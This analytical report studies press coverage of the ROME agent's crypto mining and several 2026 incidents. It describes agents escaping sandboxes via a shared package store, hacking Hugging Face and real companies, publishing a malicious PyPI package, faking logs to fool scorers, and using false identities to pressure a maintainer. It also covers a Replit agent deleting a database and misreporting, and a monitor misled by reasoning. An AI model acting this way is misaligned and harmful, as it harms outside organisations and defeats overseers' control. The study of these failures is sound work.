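Currency's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026) dates Long's post to 7 March, while the blog post *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission* (2026) dates it to 6 March and reports 1.7 million views. Both dates may be right, depending on the time zone. The Pangram Labs employee who ran the paper through an AI detector also posted the result on X, and that post's ID number dates it to about 06:30 GMT on 7 March, when it was still the evening of 6 March in California. If Long posted a few hours earlier, it would also have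 been 6 March in California but could already have been 7 March in South Africa, where Currency is based.

Axios published its story on 7 March, and The Block followed on the afternoon of 8 March. Semafor's story and Newser's *AI Bot Starts Mining Crypto on Its Own* (2026) came out on the morning of 9 March. Tom's Hardware, Futurism and Live Science also covered the story. These reports were not all independent. Newser retold the Axios story, and Semafor quoted Axios on why cryptocurrency might be useful to an AI agent, so a claim that appears in several outlets may be no better supported than one that appears in a single outlet.

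### "Freed itself" and "secretly"

Axios reported in its headline that the agent had "freed itself and started secretly mining crypto". The team's phrase, "intended sandbox", does not establish whether the agent defeated a working restriction, but "freed itself" implies that it did. The team also did not report that the model had copied itself to another computer, although the headline suggests that the agent went somewhere.

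Live Science made the same assumption when it wrote that ROME "broke out". Newser wrote that the agent slipped "out of its training box", though it added "allegedly". Axios quoted the team's phrase about the intended sandbox in its article, so a careful reader could see that the headline went further than the team's wording.

"Secretly" is easier to defend, since the team used the word "quietly". But "secretly" suggests that the agent was hiding something, and the team didn't report that it tried to. The Block described the tunnels as "covert", perhaps because SSH encrypts its traffic. SSH does that for every connection, including an engineer's ordinary login, so the encryption isn't evidence that the agent wanted to avoid detection.

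Some outlets were more cautious than the paper. Semafor wrote that the agent had "attempted to start mining", and Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* used similar wording. "Attempted" is too weak for the mining, because the team wrote that it had observed GPU capacity being used to mine. The word does suit the agent's probing of the internal network, which the team also described as attempts.

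### How a guess about motive became a finding

The Block took the team's phrase "instrumental side effects" to mean that the agent had "apparently decided on its own" that more computing resources and "financial capacity" would help it complete its tasks. The team never wrote that, although The Block did quote the original phrase, and the word "apparently" marked the rest as an interpretation.

The next day, *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) used nearly the same words in a sentence that began "Researchers confirmed". Strictly, the researchers confirmed only that nobody had programmed the behaviour, but anyone reading quickly would think they had confirmed the motive too.

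Other writers dropped the "apparently". Currency wrote on 12 March that ROME "had reached a conclusion" about the value of computing power, and Futurism's headline described the agent as mining "to Amass Funds". *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post from grith, a company developing security software for AI agents, departs furthest from the team's account of the incident. It quotes ROME's researchers as saying that the agent "independently discovered" that acquiring computing resources was a "universal sub-goal", but no such sentence appears in that account.

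Copying explains some of this. Oramas' wording is too close to The Block's to be a coincidence, and grith lists The Block among its sources. But the forum post, which was written from the paper itself, also gave the agent a financial motive, so several writers could have read that motive into the word "instrumental" independently.

Two outlets did not suggest that ROME wanted money. Cointelegraph wrote that the behaviour emerged as the agent "explored different ways to interact with its environment", which is also a guess but doesn't imply that the agent had a plan. Live Science wrote that ROME had not gone "rogue" or made a conscious decision to mine. Besides its high-score explanation, it openly speculated that ROME might have learned about mining from its training data. This second suggestion is close to the explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions.

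### Did ROME open billing accounts?

In some accounts, the agent spent Alibaba's money as well as using its processors. This claim probably comes from *The ROME Incident*, a commentary that Shira Shamban, a vice president at the security company CYE, published in SC Media on 10 March. According to Shamban, ROME carried out a "Wallet Attack", getting into "linked cloud billing accounts and corporate digital wallets" and authorising payments for better computing services. Shamban also writes that ROME disguised its mining programs under the name "sys_update" and diverted processor time worth tens of thousands of dollars.

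None of this is in the paper. The team mentioned higher running costs but gave no sum, and it did not report any payments, company wallets or disguised programs. Shamban may have had a private source but doesn't cite one. Shamban also dates the security alerts to between 3 and 7 March 2026, two months after the team had publicly described them. The story broke that week, so Shamban may have mistaken the date of the news for the date of the incident. Axios could have encouraged the mistake by calling the paper "new".

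The claim then spread. grith lists access to billing accounts as one of ROME's four unauthorised actions and writes that "researchers" described it as a "Wallet Attack", citing another website. It then explains how its own product would block the billing access and the payments. grith therefore had a commercial reason to include the claim, although careless copying would be enough to explain it.

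These additions would change what the incident means. If ROME had been buying computing services, it would have had a use for the coins, and without that detail there is no apparent reason for it to want money. A disguised mining program would be evidence of deception, which the paper doesn't provide. A reader who relied on SC Media or grith could reasonably conclude that ROME wanted money and hid what it was doing, but the details supporting both conclusions have no known source.

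### Did it happen during training?

Live Science wrote that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage" and that the firewall had flagged it instead. The team had written that its first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry". Training curves are graphs that engineers use to monitor training, for example to see whether the average reward is rising. The team meant that the firewall alerted it to the activity, which came from the training servers, before anything looked wrong on those graphs.

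A misunderstanding about reinforcement learning may have caused the error. Live Science described ROLL, the team's reinforcement learning program, as a way of optimising agents "after they've been trained". Developers call this stage "post-training", but it is still part of training. Someone who took the name literally would conclude that the mining began after training ended.

The mistake matters because an agent that behaved well throughout training and started mining only afterwards would be more alarming. It might have been hiding the tendency, or its developers might have released it without noticing. The team found the problem while it was still developing the model, and described neither of these situations.

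### Smaller departures from the paper

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* was the easiest to check against the paper, because it named the section and quoted the sentences about the tunnel and the GPUs almost in full. Cointelegraph also kept close to the text, although it wrote that ROME "went rogue". The Block was the most careful about dates, noting both the December publication and the January revision. The better reports still contain small errors.

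| Report | Claim | The ROME team's account |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | The paper was "new" | The team had posted it more than two months earlier |
| Semafor | ROME "was stopped" | The violations kept recurring; the team doesn't describe how they ended |
| Newser | The researchers "shut down the rogue behavior" | The team made new training data but published no test of whether it worked |
| heise | The researchers ruled out prompt injection | The task prompts did not ask for tunnelling or mining |
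| Tom's Hardware | The agent breached "trustworthiness barriers" | Trustworthiness was a category for sorting risks, not a barrier |
| Currency | A "money trail" led to cryptocurrency | Network alerts and the agent's logs led to the agent |
| SC Media | The GPUs were meant for "other research projects" | The mining took computing power from training |

Semafor's and Newser's claims are the most misleading of these because they give the story an ending that isn't in the paper. Similarly, heise treated as settled a question that the team had left open.

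### How the coverage became data

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Software writes and sorts the entries. An event is an "incident" if an AI system has contributed to actual harm and a "hazard" if one could plausibly do so. The software can also file an article as "complementary information", such as news of a government's response, or as unrelated.

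The summary in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* is roughly accurate. The entry treats the case as an incident, but its reasoning for this cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot's influence on a delusional person, deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service, AI toys that shared explicit material with children, and an FBI warning. That reasoning does not mention ROME, mining or a tunnel.

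The reasoning begins "The article explicitly mentions", so the software was apparently classifying a single article rather than the event in the entry's title. That article was probably a round-up of AI news that included ROME. It wasn't the Axios story, which mentioned a lawsuit of this kind but not the outages, the toys or the FBI. Once the software had linked the round-up to ROME, the harm in the other stories counted towards ROME's classification.

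"Incident" may still be the right label, though for a reason the entry's explanation doesn't give. Under the monitor's own distinction, a real financial loss of any size would make the case an incident. The team reported that the mining had used computing power and raised costs, and the entry lists the type of harm as "Economic/Property".

The OECD monitor labeled Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp case a "hazard", which is at least based on the right event and on the risk that AI systems might get around controls elsewhere. But the monitor was inconsistent in the same entry, listing "Reputational" as a type of harm after concluding that no harm had occurred.

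The two labels make ROME look like the more serious case. It may be, but the monitor based ROME's label partly on a death that had nothing to do with the agent. A researcher who counted incidents by label would include ROME and miss the mistake, which appears only in the monitor's written reasoning.

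## Which later cases in 2026 reached systems outside the test?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted on other people's computers without permission. Outside researchers found another that OpenAI hadn't announced. In the most damaging case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Anthropic's and AISI's agents already had internet access and misused it. In all cases, the agents were apparently still trying to finish their assigned tasks.

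| Test | Internet access | What the agents did outside | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking test | Blocked | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | On by mistake; the prompts said there was none | Broke into several organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI's hacking test | Allowed | Tried to trick people into running or approving harmful code | AISI's security team |
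| OpenAI's research tasks | Apparently for reading only | Swapped answers on a German wiki and other sites | The wiki's moderator |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must write an attack that uses it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do.

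The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal package store that all the sandboxes shared. Agents started leaving messages for one another in the store, and from 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Unlike the ROME paper, OpenAI's account makes clear that the agents bypassed a working restriction.

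Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the flaws in the test probably can't be exploited. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so they were more than 40 times as likely to come up there as the others.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to the others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results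 would help the group.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which ended on 13 July.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and passed part of it through public pages on the site. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. The agents also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. The harm was limited and consisted mainly of stolen data and the cost of rebuilding the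 affected machines.

### Did OpenAI miss the warning signs?

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert that agents had broken into its own research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two intrusions. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

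OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call let the run continue. On 4 July, agents crashed the package store by overloading it. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents started a new message board the next day.

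OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance at the time, but the staff who handled the June alarm had already linked the alarm to agents using the store as a message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Outsiders can't check this part of the account, because OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argues that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. METR replies to part of this criticism in its report, saying that OpenAI invited the reviewers back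 twice, gave them more data when they asked, and removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it provides little evidence about why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Early reports, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Broke Out of a Sandbox*, described the agents as trying to get the test's answer key. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions online.

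METR concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need for an answer key, because within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring program would read the record of each run and reject a flag that an agent had obtained in the wrong way.

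METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they had the flags. It is also based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, although the reviewers had to rely heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

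Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack got going, more than 90% quickly took part. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Their awareness fits the word "knowingly" in METR's definition of overreach much better than anything in the public evidence about ROME.

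Agents also clearly tried to deceive the scoring program. They developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of METR's transcripts contained faked results. All the fakes METR noticed were small tests, though more elaborate ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes METR found in transcripts OpenAI supplied, but the two may be describing different logs.

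### What did OpenAI find in the training records?

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. One of its agents repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server, and others read or copied small amounts of private data.

OpenAI searched the research model's training records and found that cheating had increased over the runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received the full reward for a correct answer. In another, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

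Agents probed systems they weren't supposed to touch more often as one of the training runs progressed. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. The ROME team published no such trend. A rising rate doesn't prove that the rewards caused the behaviour, because the model was also becoming more capable. But OpenAI has examples of the rewards themselves, which makes reinforcement learning a much better supported explanation here than for ROME's mining.

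OpenAI stresses that its customers don't use models in these conditions. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the products, but less so about the laboratory, where developers deliberately test their strongest models without those protections.

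### Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

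These tests also asked agents to find a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional company's computers. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the agents did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, so the agents broke no stated rule about targets. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they also didn't have to bypass a barrier to get online.

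The incident with the most serious impact involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The agents' fictional target had the same name as a real company, and when they couldn't get into the target, they attacked the real company. They obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on. In some, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

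In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after concluding that the system was real and unrelated to the test. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign about its newest model, but later restarted the run from several earlier points and found that the model usually continued the attack, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

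### The run that Claude decided was staged

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. A document in the exercise contained instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude planned to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software, and wait for the target to install it.

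Claude initially wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Then it decided that the site was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date on the computers, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. The date was correct, but a model trained mostly on older text might well treat it as implausible.

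Claude needed an email address to register with PyPI, but the email services it tried required a phone number. To buy one, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require a number. Like Botero's job-seeking agent, and unlike ROME, Claude had a known use for the money.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for harmful code. One system leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database. Claude dismissed the scanners as scripted characters in the exercise.

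### Did Claude really believe it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. After further experiments, it blamed "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and "recklessness" (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

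Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas during the incident Claude had clearly identified the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the results looked real, while Claude had to raise the question itself. Claude had also read a prompt, which the copies hadn't seen, stating that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to be more sceptical.

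Another experiment gives stronger evidence that a belief in the simulation was not the main reason for Claude's behaviour. The researchers reran Claude from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. Claude then acknowledged in about 88% of reruns that the target might be real, up from about 11%. Yet it took actions outside the sandbox just as often as before, in about 45% of reruns.

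When the researchers inserted a line telling Claude that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the task also helped, but the effect wore off quickly. Claude stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Claude therefore took some account of possible harm, but it tended to carry on as long as it had any doubt that the machine was real.

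Claude's written reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 run because the reasoning indicated that nothing real was at stake. A different set of monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

In September, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. The first review had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked,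 but a search that large may still have missed others.

The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas the July post had mentioned only the access and the stolen credentials. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Both always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

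### False identities in a British test

The British case included attempts to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, released on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

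The task was to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people or to use the connection only for downloads, because it assumed safety-trained models wouldn't need to be told.

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. The maintainer rejected the code, and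 a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment.

OpenAI's agents had tried to fool an automated scorer. This agent lied to people outside the test, then concealed what it had done when one of them became suspicious. On METR's deception scale, that is far more serious than anything in the public account of ROME.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. This may be how the two companies' models came into contact. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that "another lab's agent" had left in public. OpenAI doesn't name the lab, but AISI reported unsanctioned actions by only one other model, Mythos 5.

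AISI's misconfigured prompts led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within their limits, but this can explain only some of the behaviour. AISI hasn't established when the agents understood that the people were real. The Mythos 5 agent tried to cover its tracks, which suggests that it took the maintainer's suspicion seriously, but an agent that thought it was in a realistic simulation might do the same.

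AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that in several cases this was only because individual people had been alert.

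### The message board on a German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters reported that AI agents had taken over pages of DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The story, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, was based on research by a group called the Nightingale collective and on people familiar with the matter. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, beginning in May. The agents used the pages to swap ways of cheating on tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

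Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", though the names alone would prove little. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after those visits.

The next day, OpenAI acknowledged "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It called the episode a case of misalignment and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It did not say when it had learned of the incident. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation.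 OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

OpenAI hasn't explained what the agents were supposed to be doing. The researchers think OpenAI gave the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post to it. Some old websites have quirks that let visitors make changes in unusual ways, and the agents apparently used these. If the researchers are right, the agents got past a barrier, though a much weaker one than the isolation in the Hugging Face case.

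OpenAI's technical report of 26 August may have described the same kind of behaviour without mentioning the wiki. It gives a "hypothetical example" of agents putting questions and answers into web addresses on a shared page, and says this resembles what OpenAI had seen in training. Two weeks later, investigators reported that agents had used link-shortening services at two universities to communicate.

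A moderator was still looking after the wiki, although Axios called it abandoned. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, which took tens of hours. This lost time seems to have been the main harm. The agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning with "ZZZ".

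### How many other sites did the agents use?

*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reports that more sites were soon found. Six sets of investigators agree that there were more than ten, but their totals differ. One researcher counted 18, and Nightingale counted 23 credible finds. The investigators searched for text, usernames and obscure questions that also appeared on the German wiki. Reuters could not check every claim.

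Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who had linked at least 14 sites to likely agent activity. Some of these matches are probably wrong. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Axios also wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. OpenAI's phrase "several internet sites" suggests it had admitted to more than one, but it didn't name the others.

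Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes how the agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI website. The site's crime statistics are public, and the researchers said the agents had only got around its limits on automated visitors. Agents also sent tens of thousands of requests to a Vanderbilt University page, leaving one person's key in a public log.

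Reuters judged that the use of these sites "falls short of hacking" and was in some ways closer to spam. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, had earlier called the agents' efforts to tamper with the German wiki a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputed. Olejnik also pointed out that companies can explain misconduct in a hacking test by saying they had asked the agent to hack. These agents were answering questions about subjects such as cancer rates in Iowa, and they still looked for ways around their limits.

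Clark (2026) worries in *Import AI 472* that channels like these could help groups of agents develop their own goals, but the public evidence doesn't show that yet. The agents on the wiki and in the Hugging Face attack mostly shared ways to pass their tests, and METR found much the same motive in the agents' private reasoning.

### Who has to report such cases?

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. The date matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the case. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws already passed in the United States would not have covered it.

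OpenAI began using its own voluntary reporting framework later that month. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first disclosures on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report problems internally. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of the six involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient".

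## Are these cases of the same kind?

BrowseComp, the Hugging Face attack and AISI's test are probably cases of the same kind. In all three, agents trained to finish tasks kept going when the intended method failed, using another that nobody had intended. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails looks different, because her agent apparently lost an instruction while its task was going smoothly. There isn't enough evidence to classify the ROME incident, since its developers haven't shown why the agent mined cryptocurrency.

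"The same kind" here means having the same cause. That is more useful than grouping cases by outcome, because a remedy for one should then help with the others. The outcomes vary a good deal:

| Case | Beyond the task | Rule broken | Barrier crossed | Concealment | Effect on outsiders | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes | None reported | Unclear | None reported | None reported | Weak: two paragraphs from the developers |
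| BrowseComp | Disputed | None known | Yes, a weak one | None reported | None beyond misleading scores | Good: extracts from the model's reasoning, but no prompt |
| Yue's emails | Yes | Yes | No | None reported | None; the user lost emails | Fair: the user's posts and a screenshot |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, from the scoring program | Stolen data, rebuilt servers | Strong: accounts from both companies and outside reviewers |
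| AISI's test | Yes | Disputed | Yes, GitHub's but not the sandbox | Yes, from real people | Attempted attacks, no harm found | Good: AISI's own detailed report |

### Entries that need explaining

Whether the agents in AISI's test broke a rule depends on a prompt that outsiders haven't seen. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. But OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Perhaps the prompt set a general limit without mentioning these actions. AISI also says some agents wrongly believed they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, which suggests they had read some statement of that scope.

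AISI is right that no agent broke out of its sandbox, but one used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Those restrictions are also a barrier, even though AISI didn't build them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that its instructions were to exploit the assigned target, "not external HF". This doesn't show that a person had told the agents to leave other companies alone, because an agent can understand the limits of a task without being told them.

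The concealment column is limited evidence of how the agents differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 made no attempt to hide its actions when it published a harmful package on PyPI. In AISI's test, the same model edited its earlier activity and, as SC Media (2026) reports, used a second account to discredit Sinan Can Demir, who had warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware. One obvious difference is that Demir had challenged the model in public. Nobody is known to have challenged the agents in the ROME and BrowseComp cases while they were working, so their lack of concealment is weak evidence of what they would have done if challenged.

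The evidence on the Hugging Face attack is the strongest because the victim, the developer and outside reviewers each examined records of it, although OpenAI limited what the reviewers could examine.

A 2025 case resembles Yue's but is more serious. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could undo the deletion. IST concludes that the agent was trying to stop people from intervening. That may be so, but a model that fills gaps with invented data and guesses wrongly about backups would leave much the same evidence.

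### The case for a common cause

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for finishing a task but not for stopping at the right moment. An agent trained this way should be most likely to overstep when permitted methods fail. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) interprets the summer incidents this way, finding that the agents focused on "completing the task at hand (or appearing to complete it)" and were not pursuing a broader goal. AISI gives much the same explanation for its own case.

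The behaviour tended to appear after long effort and on very hard tasks, which supports this reading. Claude spent about 30 million tokens on honest research before it went looking for BrowseComp's answer key. Nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mainly responsible had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

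A smaller incident in May is a simpler example of the pattern. OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that relied on files stored online, but the agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted to make the internal package store fetch the files. The attempt failed and nobody was harmed, but the agent had responded to a blocked task by attacking the nearest available system.

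The office-style tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also support this reading, because agents took forbidden shortcuts more often when the researchers blocked the official procedure.

IST also lists three conditions that the summer incidents shared: developers or testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. These conditions help explain why the behaviour reached outsiders, but not why it began, since agents overstepped in only ten of AISI's 122 runs, all of which had the filters disabled and internet access.

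Persistence doesn't fully explain what the agents did at Hugging Face either. METR found that they already had a cheat that worked on every task, so they could have stopped. They continued because they wrongly believed they hadn't yet done enough to pass. A better description of the pattern is that agents persist until they think they will get credit.

Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Others read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Hard tasks and similar training evidently made the behaviour more likely, but not inevitable.

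### Does ROME fit the pattern?

*Let It Flow* seems to rule out the possibility that ROME was persisting with its task. It describes the tunnelling and mining as "not required for task completion under the intended sandbox constraints". An agent persisting with a task should be doing something that helps with it.

But an unnecessary action can still be an attempt to finish the task. OpenAI's agents gained no points by attacking Hugging Face, and Claude didn't strictly need BrowseComp's answer key, since the questions are meant to have answers on the open web. In both cases, the agents' written reasoning connects the action to the task. The ROME team published no such reasoning, and it is hard to think of a task that mining would help with.

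The words "under the intended sandbox constraints" also leave open the possibility that a sandbox was faulty. If so, the normal way of doing the task might have failed, and the agent might have opened a tunnel to get around the fault. A faulty sandbox is a much weaker explanation for the mining.

The Hugging Face records suggest another possibility, that an agent can begin with an ordinary task and end up gathering resources the task doesn't need. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group later. One noted that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. However, those agents had a message board and hundreds of peers, while the ROME team reported no contact between agents.

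The team probably still has the records it would need to test whether ROME belongs with the others. If persistence caused the mining, the episodes should start late in an attempt, after several failures, and mostly on tasks the agent seldom passed. If the agent was repeating commands it had learned from text, the mining should depend much more on the task's subject than on its difficulty. If malicious files caused it, the episodes should be concentrated in a few projects, however easy those were.

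### The case against a common kind

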